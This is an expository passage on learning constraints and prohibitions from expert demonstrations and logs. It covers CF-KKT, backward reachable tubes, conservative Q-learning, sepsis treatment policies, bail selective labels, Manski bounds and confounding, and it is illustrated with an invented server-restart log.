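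*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) states the same conditions for whole trajectories with many constraints. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) used these conditions to find all the constraints under which no small change would improve the demonstrations. Their method classifies a situation as guaranteed unsafe if every constraint that fits the demonstrations forbids it, guaranteed safe if every such constraint permits it, and undetermined otherwise. If the only demonstration comes from the driver who prefers 80, a speed of 70 is safe and 90 is undetermined. Adding a demonstration from the driver held to 100 makes 90 safe and 110 unsafe.

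An undetermined verdict is useful because it separates situations where the experts obeyed a rule from those the log has no information about. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm has to either forbid or permit the latter. The guarantees, however, depend on the real constraint having a shape the analyst allowed for, such as a set of boxes.

### CF-KKT

The KKT conditions apply to what experts did, so they give little information about situations that the experts never entered. An older method, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), filled this gap by sampling trajectories that it could assume to be unsafe, but it needed to know how the system moves. In October 2026, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, combined the two ideas in a method called CF-KKT, which learns the movement from the demonstrations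 as well. It works as follows:

1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next situation from the current situation and act.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and randomly alter the acts in 64 different ways.
3. Use the network to predict where each altered sequence leads. Add up its reward, including an estimate of what the agent could still earn afterwards.
4. Do the same for the expert's own acts from the same starting point, and label every altered sequence that earns more as forbidden.
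5. Train a second network, the constraint, to give high values to the forbidden sequences and to satisfy an approximate version of the KKT conditions on the demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues prove that step 4 is correct if the predictions are perfect and the expert found the best permitted trajectory. Suppose an altered sequence earned more than the expert's and broke no rule. The expert could then have used it, continued in the best permitted way, and earned more overall. This contradicts the assumption that the expert's trajectory was the best permitted one, so an altered sequence that earns more must break a rule somewhere.

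They tested the method on simulated robots, each with a rule that the learner could not see. The main baseline was ICSDICE, a 2024 method that learns from 50,000 steps by experts and 200,000 steps by policies that may break the rule. CF-KKT learned its constraint from the expert steps alone. The table gives the average number of steps that broke the rule in an episode of 1,000 steps:

| Robot | Rule | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
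|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed at most 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Limited joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle at most 0.3 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | No further back than −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed at most 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT did better on all five tasks, although the walker still broke its rule in 7% of steps. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 48.9 for the half-cheetah. For both methods, Zhang and colleagues used the learned constraint to filter out steps that looked unsafe from data that included the 200,000 mixed steps, then trained the robots' final policies on what remained. The experiment therefore shows that CF-KKT can learn a constraint without recorded violations, but not that the whole training process can do without them.

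In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and real forbidden areas averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match. The share of steps inside the forbidden area fell from 14–21% to 4–9%. Even a planner with the true map spent up to 6% of its steps there, because it cut across corners.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the labels against the real rules and found that 92% to 100% of the sequences labelled forbidden contained a violation, depending on the robot. But the proof implies only that at least one step in the sequence breaks a rule, while training raises the constraint's average value over all the steps, including harmless ones. For the hopper, a quarter of the steps in the labelled sequences were permitted.

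The learned constraints were too strict on all five tasks. For example, the hopper's real rule permits 45% of the steps in the mixed data, but the learned one only 24%. Without the KKT conditions, the constraint forbade every step in the mixed data. With only the KKT conditions, it permitted too much on four of the five tasks.

### How the assumptions fail

These methods assume that the reward is known or can be recovered, that the experts come close to maximising it, and that the recorded situation includes everything the experts took into account. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the method can infer a false constraint.

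An algorithm that assumes the wrong reward can infer a constraint that does not exist. If the driver who kept to 100 km/h simply wanted to save fuel, an analyst who assumed a preferred speed of 130 would wrongly infer a speed limit. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network's approximation, violations per episode rose from 15.3 to 89.4 for the ant with limited joint speeds and from 54.3 to 133.5 for the half-cheetah. Training the network to match the slope of the true reward as well reduced these to 67.0 and 51.1, but that requires access to the true reward, which nobody has for engineers who care about finishing quickly, avoiding blame and getting home on time.

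Experts also overlook good options, which an algorithm can mistake for forbidden ones. If the people in the storeroom had not known about a shortcut, the algorithm would have inferred that the shortcut was forbidden. CF-KKT labels any nearby behaviour that earns more than the expert's as a violation, so a system that found a real improvement on human work would learn that it was forbidden. An algorithm can also miss a real constraint because an expert broke it. Scobee and Sastry's method infers only constraints that every demonstration respects, so a single violation in a log of thousands of sessions would prevent it from finding the constraint.

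Hidden context can make an algorithm forbid too much or too little. Suppose the bottom row of the storeroom had flooded in the week when the ten people crossed. They were right to avoid it, but an algorithm without a record of the water would forbid it on dry days too. In the invented restart log, a method that must permit everything the experts did cannot forbid forced restarts at all if it has no record of which servers were drained, so it misses the rule against forcing restarts on servers that still carry traffic.

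Liu and colleagues give the example of cars merging on a motorway, where the safe gap depends on speed, traffic and weather. If the log omits the weather, a method that treats every demonstrated action as permitted would allow the smallest gap any driver left, even if that driver was on a dry road and the next car is merging in a storm. Research on causal imitation learning examines when copying experts still works even though the experts saw things that the log doesn't record.

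### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Even perfect data may not settle what the rule is. A constraint is identifiable if no other explanation would produce the same behaviour. In the storeroom, suppose there is no rule about the hatch, but people dislike stepping on it as much as they dislike walking six extra steps. Routes through the centre then become a thousand times less likely relative to the others, and there is a 93% chance that ten people would all avoid the hatch. With a strict rule the chance is 100%, so seeing all ten avoid it is only weak evidence for the rule. The two explanations would predict clearly different behaviour only if avoiding the hatch became hard enough, for example because boxes blocked both outer rows, since people who merely disliked the hatch would then cross it.

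The usual response is to assume that the reward is observable and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. This convention for choosing among explanations does not always give a single answer. In the storeroom, forbidding any one of the three squares in the bottom row explains the data equally well.

Demonstrations of several tasks narrow down the possible constraints. Suppose other people in the storeroom start in the bottom left corner and have to fetch a box from the bottom right. They walk along the bottom row despite the draught, so no square in it can be forbidden. Others have to go from the middle of the top row to the middle of the bottom row, and they walk around the centre although the direct route crosses it. Among constraints on squares, only the one on the centre is consistent with all these routes and explains the detours.

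In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), Kim, Swamy and colleagues present an algorithm that trains one policy for each task and looks for a single constraint that separates all of these policies from all of the experts. They tested it in a simulated maze with ten tasks, where it had to infer the walls. From one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and averaging them also failed, because each constraint contained false walls in places the expert never went during that task. Learning from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

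Kim and colleagues also worked out when the constraint is fully identifiable. Identifying it requires as many different experts as there are pairs of situations and acts, or 36 for a storeroom with nine squares and four moves. The constraint must limit what every expert does, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. Kim and colleagues consider these conditions too demanding for realistic problems, so they prove a weaker result. If the observed tasks are a large enough random sample, a learner that obeys the inferred constraint will be about as safe and successful as the experts, on average, in new tasks of the same kind. An average may not be enough for a prohibition, because the worst accidents may happen in tasks too rare to affect the average.

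Another experiment used a single task with experts whose actions contained random noise. The algorithm did not recover the exact constraint, but the policy it learned was as safe as the experts' and earned more reward.

### Failure and unavoidable failure

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint inference generally recovers the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, which control engineers call the backward reachable tube. This set includes the failures themselves, such as hitting a wall, and the earlier states that inevitably lead to them. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If there is a wall ahead with no way around it, a careful driver will never be 30 metres from it at that speed. An algorithm that learns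 from such drivers will forbid being there, although the car has not yet hit anything.

The proof has two steps. First, someone who never fails also never enters a state from which failure is certain. Forbidding the failure and forbidding the whole tube therefore lead to the same behaviour, and no demonstration can distinguish them. Second, an ideal algorithm compares how often experts and an unconstrained learner visit each state:

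ĉ(x) = log [ρ_learner(x) / ρ_expert(x)]

Here ρ is the frequency of visits and ĉ is the learned constraint. The unconstrained learner behaves randomly enough to visit every state sometimes. Experts never visit the tube, so ĉ is infinite there. If they sometimes visit every other state, ĉ is finite everywhere else, and the algorithm recovers exactly the tube. Real demonstrations seldom cover every safe state, so the learned set can also include safe states that no expert visited.

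Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars driving around a circular obstacle, with about 200 combinations of start and goal. One car could change its speed and direction about twice as sharply as the other. The obstacle was the same for both, but the algorithm inferred a larger forbidden area for the less agile car. Both areas were similar to the tubes a standard solver calculated.

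A learned constraint depends on what the experts were able to do. For example, a car that brakes twice as hard as the experts' car needs 20 metres to stop instead of 40, so a constraint learned from the experts' car would keep it too far from a wall. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from systems with different abilities and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid.

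The same problem arises when software learns from people. Engineers who need an hour to restore a database may avoid changes that would be safe for an agent able to restore it in seconds, and the agent would learn a prohibition it does not need. People can also recover from some situations that software cannot, for example by phoning a colleague or pulling out a cable. An agent learning from their log would infer that those situations are permitted, and could enter one with no way to prevent the failure.

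## Acts that were avoided have no recorded outcomes

We can correctly infer that an act is forbidden without knowing whether it would do harm. To learn whether the ban on injecting adrenaline into fingers prevented injuries, someone had to examine fingers that surgeons had injected despite the ban.

### Gaps that more data can and cannot fill

More data fills only the gaps that arise by chance, because N sessions in situation x will contain about N × π₀(a | x) cases of act a. If the probability π₀(a | x) is small but not zero, the act will turn up in a long enough log. If it is zero, the expected count is zero for every N, which epidemiologists call a deterministic failure of positivity.

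Churilov and colleagues give examples of both from stroke care. Guidelines generally rule out clot-dissolving drugs for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke, so even a registry ten times the size would include almost no such patients who received the drugs. A registry might also, by chance, include nobody aged 70 to 73 who had a clot removed mechanically, although it includes younger and older patients who did. A larger registry would probably fill that gap, and in the meantime an analyst can cautiously interpolate from the ages on either side. Extrapolating past the youngest or oldest treated patient is riskier, so Churilov and colleagues prefer to drop those ages from the study. That is sensible for estimating a treatment's average effect, but the uncovered cases are the ones that matter for judging whether a prohibition is justified.

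A prohibition that everyone obeys produces a deterministic failure, even though the act is physically possible. If people occasionally break the prohibition, more data could fill the gap, but collecting it can cause harm. In the invented restart log, engineers forced 2 restarts in 8,000 sessions on loaded servers. At that rate, a company would need 400,000 such sessions to collect 100 forced restarts, and those restarts would cause about 60 outages.

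Without a field for draining, the agent's log has only one recorded situation, so positivity appears to hold and the agent cannot detect the gap. Adding the field would expose it. Churilov and colleagues describe the same trade-off in medicine, where including a variable can reveal that some groups have no comparison cases, while omitting it can bias the comparison.

### How a learner fills the gap

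Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed log, without trying anything out. Many of its algorithms estimate a value Q(x, a), the total reward to expect from taking act a in situation x and acting as well as possible afterwards. They repeatedly update the estimate with

Q(x, a) ← r + γ max Q(x′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward, x′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over every act a′ available there. Some of those acts never occur in the log. A neural network still produces a number for them, and the maximum picks out whichever number is too high.

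Suppose one act has a long record and is worth 10, while ten others have no record and are each worth 5. If the network's guesses about those ten have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5, the highest guess will average 12.7, so the learner will usually prefer an untried act worth half as much as the familiar one. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that a learner that could experiment would try the act, see the disappointing result and correct its guess. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which standard algorithms, trained only on a fixed dataset, did worse than the mediocre policy that had produced it, and the gap widened with larger datasets.

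This happened in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which used the intensive-care records of 19,275 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the learner chose one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It received a reward at the end if the patient survived and a penalty if the patient died.

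The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway because they were so ill. The records therefore contained many deaths after aggressive treatment and hardly any outcomes for minimal treatment, and the algorithm ranked minimal treatment higher.

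An earlier sepsis policy had the same flaw. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) reports that the policy's designers blamed the small number of severe cases in their data. But additional severe cases would hardly have helped, because doctors would have treated those patients aggressively too. The data lacked severely ill patients whom doctors had left untreated.

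A learner's guess about missing outcomes can also err in the opposite direction. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) reduced the choice of treatments from the usual 25 to nine so that each would have more cases. Its learner consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, whereas clinicians had given them only about 40% of the time. The learner's estimated uncertainty grew as patients deteriorated into states that were uncommon in the data. Smaller design choices also affect which treatments a learner recommends. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' conditions into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

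### Evaluating a policy that nobody followed

One might hope to catch such mistakes by testing the learned policy on the records before anybody uses it. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. A common method, importance sampling, reweights the recorded cases so that they resemble what the new policy would have produced. If π_e is the new policy, a case with the acts a₁, a₂, … in the situations x₁, x₂, … gets the weight

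w = [π_e(a₁ | x₁) / π₀(a₁ | x₁)] × [π_e(a₂ | x₂) / π₀(a₂ | x₂)] × …

and the estimated value of the policy is the average of w × R over all N cases, where R is the outcome of each case. Acts that people took less often than the new policy would take them count for more.

Suppose the log did record draining, and the policy being evaluated is "always force a restart" on loaded servers. Each of the 2 forced restarts gets a weight of 8,000/2, or 4,000, and the other 7,998 sessions get a weight of zero. The true risk of an outage is 60%, but the estimate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. It has a 16% chance of being 0%, because that is the chance that neither restart caused an outage. If the engineers had always obeyed the rule, every session would have a weight of zero, and the formula would again return zero outages, as if the act were safe.

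The problem gets much worse with many steps. If the new policy picks a single act at each step, one mismatch reduces the weight of the whole case to zero. If doctors agree with the policy 70% of the time at each step, only about 1% of cases match it over 13 steps, the average stay in Gottesman and colleagues' data. Of their 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout, and those patients stayed for only 3.7 steps on average. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167.

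The estimates were therefore useless for telling good policies from bad ones. Some versions of importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. A more stable version rated "never treat anyone" above every other policy, because the only patients who matched it were those who had needed no treatment. Estimates from a model of how patients respond varied less but were far too optimistic, implying that nobody would die in a group where 21% had died.

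A simpler check also failed. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to what the learned policy recommended, but Gottesman and colleagues got a similar curve for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anybody, so this pattern isn't good evidence for the learned policy.

### What clinical studies do now

Gottesman and colleagues advised researchers to consider only acts that people had taken often enough to evaluate, and policies close to what doctors already do. Many later studies work this way. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied when to give drugs that remove excess fluid to hospital patients who need oxygen. They barred the learner from choosing acts that clinicians were unlikely to take, and grouped patients' conditions into 60 states.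 In 36 of these, where the choice seemed to make little difference, the policy left the decision to the clinicians. In 22 it recommended what most of them did anyway. It went against the majority in only two, where clinicians had still given the drug about a third of the time, so the log contained more than a thousand decisions to give it.

This caution made the evaluation much more reliable. The effective sample size, a measure of how many cases the estimate rests on, was 3,168 out of 6,805. Without the rule of deferring to clinicians, no policy the study tested reached an effective sample size of 10%. Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, though the interval around this difference reaches zero.

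*Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* similarly recommends only levels of herbal treatment that occur in its data. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) scores its sepsis policy partly by how often its choices match those of clinicians. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports diagnostics of the weights and evaluates a policy with different models from the one that helps choose the policy's treatments.

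These precautions do not make every estimate believable. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a cautious algorithm on 3,070 patients, and it recommended steroids less often than clinicians gave them. On the first day in a second group of hospitals, it would have treated 22% of patients instead of 47%. But the study excluded patients with no record of receiving steroids, so it provides little evidence about withholding them altogether. Its reported values also look too high. Survival earned +1 and death −1, and since 39% of the patients died, the clinicians' policy should average about 0.23. The study also tried small daily rewards for improvement, but these could add at most about 1.05 over seven days. Yet the evaluation put the clinicians' policy at 1.84 and the learned one at 1.94.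 The researchers treat the policy as a source of hypotheses and note that a cautious algorithm cannot remove bias in how doctors chose treatments.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) gives one reason why such evaluations can mislead. Most studies average their records over fixed periods, often four hours. In real intensive-care records, averaging reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of paired glucose readings and insulin changes, so that a reading that had prompted a change looked like the result of that change. Frost and colleagues then trained learners on simulated diabetes patients, where they could check the predictions. Every learner trained on four-hour averages did worse than the simulated clinician it had learned from, yet evaluation on averaged data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than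 the learners achieved.

Few researchers run the corresponding check on people. Of 50 clinical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 tested their policies only on historical data, and three tested them in a prospective human trial. Even comparing a result with existing trials can raise doubts about it. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, urges caution about OVISS, a study that learned when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock, because its estimated effect on mortality was larger than one would expect from randomised trials. In those trials, the estimated risk of death with the drug was 0.95 times the risk without it, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04.

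### Pessimism about acts outside the log

Instead of trusting a high guess about an unfamiliar act, an algorithm can deliberately lower it. In its general form, this pessimism replaces the estimated value Q̂ with

Q̃(x, a) = Q̂(x, a) − Γ(x, a)

where the penalty Γ is large if the log contains few cases of a in x. The algorithm then chooses the act with the highest Q̃.

Conservative Q-learning, the method of Kumar and colleagues, builds the penalty into training. It minimises

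α (E_ν[Q(x, a)] − E_π₀[Q(x, a)]) + ½ (squared prediction error on the log)

The first average uses acts from a distribution ν that gives more weight to acts the learner currently rates highly. The second uses the acts that people took. Training therefore lowers the values of highly rated acts and raises the values of recorded ones, while the last term keeps the values close to the recorded outcomes. The number α sets the strength of the first two effects.

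For a single decision with a separate value for each act, one can solve this exactly by setting the derivative to zero:

Q(x, a) = r̄(x, a) − α [ν(a | x) / π₀(a | x) − 1]

Here r̄ is the average recorded reward. In the restart log, engineers forced a restart in 1.02% of sessions. If an outage has a reward of −1 and ν gives both acts equal probability, the penalty on forcing a restart is 48α. With α = 1, the act's value falls from −0.02 to about −48, so the agent will not force a restart on any server. This prevents outages on loaded servers but also rules out useful restarts on drained ones.

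The penalty depends on how rarely people took an act, not on its outcome. If engineers take a harmless act and a disastrous one equally rarely, both get the same penalty. As π₀ approaches zero the penalty grows without limit, so the learner in effect forbids anything that nobody did. Kumar and colleagues prove that their method does not overestimate the value of a policy if α is large enough, but to keep the derivation simple they assume that people took every act with some positive probability in every recorded situation. The proof therefore does not cover the acts that a strict prohibition rules out.

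Pessimism fixes the sepsis error because withholding treatment from the sickest patients was rare and would receive a heavy penalty. Conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods on many benchmark tasks. On several datasets of human behaviour, it was the only method in the comparison that beat simple copying. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the theoretical advantage. The usual guarantees without pessimism require a log that covers every policy the learner might consider, whereas a pessimistic learner can do about as well as any policy the log covers, even if there are large gaps elsewhere.

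A pessimistic learner will probably not discover that an avoided act is good. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. Under the weakest assumptions in *A Tutorial* (2025), the learner is not guaranteed to beat the best policy already in the data. For example, a pessimistic learner trained on surgeons' records would have avoided injecting adrenaline into fingers for as long as the surgeons did.

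Tuning α can reduce this but not remove it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual range of α as 1 to 10 and describes a way to adjust it automatically so that the learner does not become "uselessly pessimistic". The right setting depends on who produced the log. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random behaviour on two simulated robots and found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the proportion of random behaviour rose.

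A system that avoids an act for this reason has no evidence that the act is harmful. Designers should record such acts as undetermined, as Chou, Ozay and Berenson's method does for situations that the demonstrations leave open. Otherwise, someone who later reads the system's list of prohibitions could easily mistake a lack of data for evidence of danger.

### Dead-end discovery

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) try to identify treatments that lead to dead ends, without working out which treatment is best. A patient has reached a dead end when a bad outcome will follow whatever anyone does next.

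It learns two value functions from the same records, neither of which discounts later events:

- Q_D comes from a version of the task in which the only reward is −1, on reaching death. Its value lies between −1 and 0.
- Q_R comes from a version in which the only reward is +1, on reaching recovery. Its value lies between 0 and 1.

Both assume the best possible treatment from the next step onwards. So −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest probability of death that is still achievable after giving treatment a in state s, and 1 + Q_D(s, a) is the greatest remaining hope of survival. Fatemi and colleagues then limit how often a policy π may choose the treatment:

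π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

Suppose a treatment leads to death or a dead end with probability 80%. The lowest achievable probability of death is then at least 80%, because no later treatment can save a patient who has reached a dead end. So Q_D is at most −0.8, and the policy is allowed to choose the treatment at most 20% of the time. Q_R is a check, since a treatment that leads to a dead end must also have little chance of leading to recovery.

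This rule is a weak prohibition unless death is certain. If a forced restart on a loaded server has a 60% chance of causing an outage, the rule still allows the agent to choose it 40% of the time. The limit on each act also depends only on that act's own risk. If the only two treatments each leave a 70% risk of death, the rule allows each at most 30% of the time, and no policy can satisfy it without a third option.

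For sepsis, Fatemi and colleagues used thresholds on the two values to raise warnings instead of enforcing the limit. They trained the method on most of a group of 19,611 patients and tested it on the rest, 282 of whom died. It flagged as harmful more than 12% of the treatments that those 282 patients received 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It classified 2.7% of those patients as already in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. About a third of the patients who died stayed above the stricter warning threshold for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

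These numbers show that the method recognises patients who are likely to die, but not that other treatments would have saved them, because nobody observed the same patients under other treatments. Fatemi and colleagues argue that treatment played a part, since patients who died and those who survived looked similar until shortly before the first warning, and the estimated values fell before that warning. They had not tested the method on another hospital's data or asked clinicians to review the treatments it flagged.

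The method can rule out only acts that somebody took. The value −1 enters the calculation only through recorded deaths, and no recorded death follows an unrecorded act. In a table of values that starts at zero, an untried act always keeps Q_D = 0, so the rule places no limit on it. Conservative Q-learning would forbid the same act on the same data.

The error can also spread to earlier acts. Q_D is calculated as if the best next treatment will be chosen, so one untried treatment with a value of zero makes a hopeless state look escapable, and the acts that led there then look safe too. A neural network estimates the value from similar cases instead of leaving it at zero, but Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is probably still extrapolating. To limit the error, they judge a patient's state by the median value over all treatments instead of the highest.

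### Bail decisions and lenient judges

Court records have the same kind of gap. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and an algorithm meant to help must predict whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes these algorithms try to predict. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because people's past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the underlying difficulty as having to evaluate a new system on data from the system it is meant to improve.

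For detained defendants, the log may even record a court appearance, which looks like an outcome. But they appear because they are in custody, so the entry does not show whether they would have come if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that all the methods for filling in these missing outcomes depend on unverifiable assumptions.

Differences between judges can recover some of them. Suppose a court assigns cases at random to two judges, so that both see the same mix of defendants (the numbers here are invented):

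| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released, per 100 defendants | 60 | 90 |
| Failed to appear, per 100 defendants | 6 | 12.6 |

If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 30 extra releases account for the 6.6 extra failures. Defendants only the lenient judge would release therefore fail to appear 22% of the time, compared with 10% for those both would release. Nobody could calculate the 22% figure from the strict judge's records alone.

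Besides random assignment, the comparison requires that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. Otherwise, the two groups of released people differ by more than the 30 extra releases, and the subtraction no longer gives the failure rate for those 30. The judges must also affect the outcome only through the decision to release, which would be false if, for instance, the lenient judge's court also sent better reminders.

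A similar method could work for engineers. If a rota assigns sessions more or less at random, and some engineers are quicker to force a restart than others, the difference in their outage rates would show what the additional restarts did, provided the bolder engineers are not also better at restarting servers. But the method cannot show what would have happened if the ten defendants in every hundred whom even the lenient judge detains had been released. Nor can it show what would happen if someone broke the most widely shared prohibitions, because nobody in the records breaks them.

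### Bounds without assumptions

It is possible to calculate how much the log establishes with no assumptions about the missing outcomes at all. The economist Charles Manski developed the approach, which simply tries the best and worst values they could have. With Y = 1 for a bad outcome, as before,

P(Y = 1 and A = a) ≤ E[Y(a)] ≤ P(Y = 1 and A = a) + P(A ≠ a)

In the restart log, engineers forced 102 restarts, and 2 of those sessions had an outage. Nobody knows what a forced restart would have done in the other 9,898 sessions. Always restarting could therefore cause anywhere from 2 outages in 10,000 sessions (0.02%), if all the other restarts were harmless, to 9,900 (99%), if they all caused outages. In this invented example, a restart has a 1% risk of causing an outage on the fifth of servers that are drained and a 60% risk on the rest, so the true figure is 48.2%, but the log is consistent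 with any figure in that range.

The bounds for never forcing a restart are much closer together. Engineers refrained in 9,898 sessions, 99 of which had outages. Only the outcomes for the other 102 sessions are missing, so the risk lies between 0.99% and 2.01%. The distance between the bounds always equals the share of sessions in which people did something else, so ten million sessions in the same proportions would give the same bounds.

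Bail data gives a less extreme result because judges often took the risky act. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) reports that judges in one jurisdiction released 69% of defendants without setting bail, and that 15% of these failed to appear. If judges had released everyone this way, between 10% and 41% would have failed to appear, depending on how the other 31% would have behaved. Some of those defendants paid bail and went free, but their outcomes cannot narrow the range without a further assumption, because having money at stake may change whether a person turns up.

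Such bounds can never prove that an act is more harmful than its alternative, because any log is consistent with the act having made no difference to the outcome of any session. Always forcing a restart, rather than never forcing one, changes the risk by between −2 and +98 percentage points.

To narrow the range, an analyst has to assume something about why people avoided the act. A natural assumption is that the engineers chose well, so a forced restart would have been at least as risky in the sessions where they avoided it as in those where they did it. This raises the minimum risk of always restarting from 0.02% to 2 in 102, or about 2%. That minimum is still slightly below the highest possible risk of never restarting, so the assumption does not establish that forced restarts are worse. The assumption can also be wrong, as it was for most of the fingers that surgeons kept free of adrenaline.

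## How unrecorded circumstances distort the verdict on an act

The bounds on a forced restart are so wide because they don't depend on any assumption about why the engineers chose as they did. Competent people fit their acts to the circumstances, including some that are never logged. Most learning algorithms assume there were no such unlogged circumstances, and the resulting error, which epidemiologists call confounding, can make an act look safer or more dangerous than it is.

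Confounding by contraindication arises because people withhold an act when they expect it to do harm. The record then contains mostly safe cases, so the act looks safer than it is. Confounding by indication arises because the reason for taking an act also affects the outcome. People often act because something is already going wrong, which makes the act look more dangerous than it is. Some papers, including *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024), use "confounding by indication" for both. Anyone inferring prohibitions should keep them apart, because confounding by contraindication leads to too few prohibitions and confounding by indication leads to too many.

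### Acts that look too safe

In the invented restart log, outages followed 2 of the 102 forced restarts, so an agent would put the risk at about 2%. If it then forced restarts regardless of traffic, the real rate across drained and loaded servers would be

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 60% = 48.2%

The size of the error follows from a general formula:

E[Y | A = a] − E[Y(a)] = P(A ≠ a) × (E[Y(a) | A = a] − E[Y(a) | A ≠ a])

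The left side is the recorded risk minus the true risk. The bracket on the right is the act's risk in the cases where people took it minus the risk it would have carried in the cases where they did not. In the sessions where engineers held back, a forced restart would have caused an outage 48.7% of the time. The error is therefore 0.99 × (2% − 48.7%), or about −46 percentage points, and a longer log would not reduce it.

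The log would be slightly more misleading if the engineers had better judgement. If they had never forced a restart on a loaded server, the recorded risk would have been 1%, but the agent would still have caused outages 48% of the time.

Hospital records misled a pneumonia model in a similar way. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, which rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived in 86% of comparisons, against 77% for a simpler statistical model. But another system, which learned readable rules from the same data, had produced a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

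Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients, and a model trained on the records predicted that they were at lower risk. The prediction was accurate for people who received intensive care, but a hospital that relied on it would have sent patients with asthma home without that care. The records included asthma, which was the doctors' reason for the treatment, but the model left out the treatment itself. The researchers decided not to use the project's neural network because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could find. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 patients, and the asthma rule reappeared in a form that doctors could spot and correct.

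People also hold back from acting in cases that will end badly anyway. Stürmer (2019), in *Pharmacoepidemiology*, notes that patients close to death are less likely to receive statins or flu vaccines, since they have little to gain from prevention. Comparing treated with untreated patients therefore makes both treatments look better than they are. Patients' own habits have the same effect. Stürmer cites a pooled analysis of 21 trials in which patients who took their medicine reliably had 45% lower odds of dying than those who did not. Among patients on a placebo, the reduction was 44%. The placebo can't have kept them alive, so the difference must come from the kind of people who take pills as instructed.

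### Acts that look too dangerous

In another hypothetical log of 10,000 sessions, engineers force a restart only when a server is about to fail. They do so 100 times, and 50 outages follow. Without the restarts, 90 of those servers would have gone down, so the engineers prevented 40 outages. The other 9,900 sessions also had 50 outages in total. If the log omits the warning signs, a learner will find outages in 50% of the sessions with a forced restart, compared with 1% of all sessions, and the act will look disastrous.

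Writing A = 1 for a forced restart and A = 0 for none, the apparent effect has two parts:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] + (E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0])

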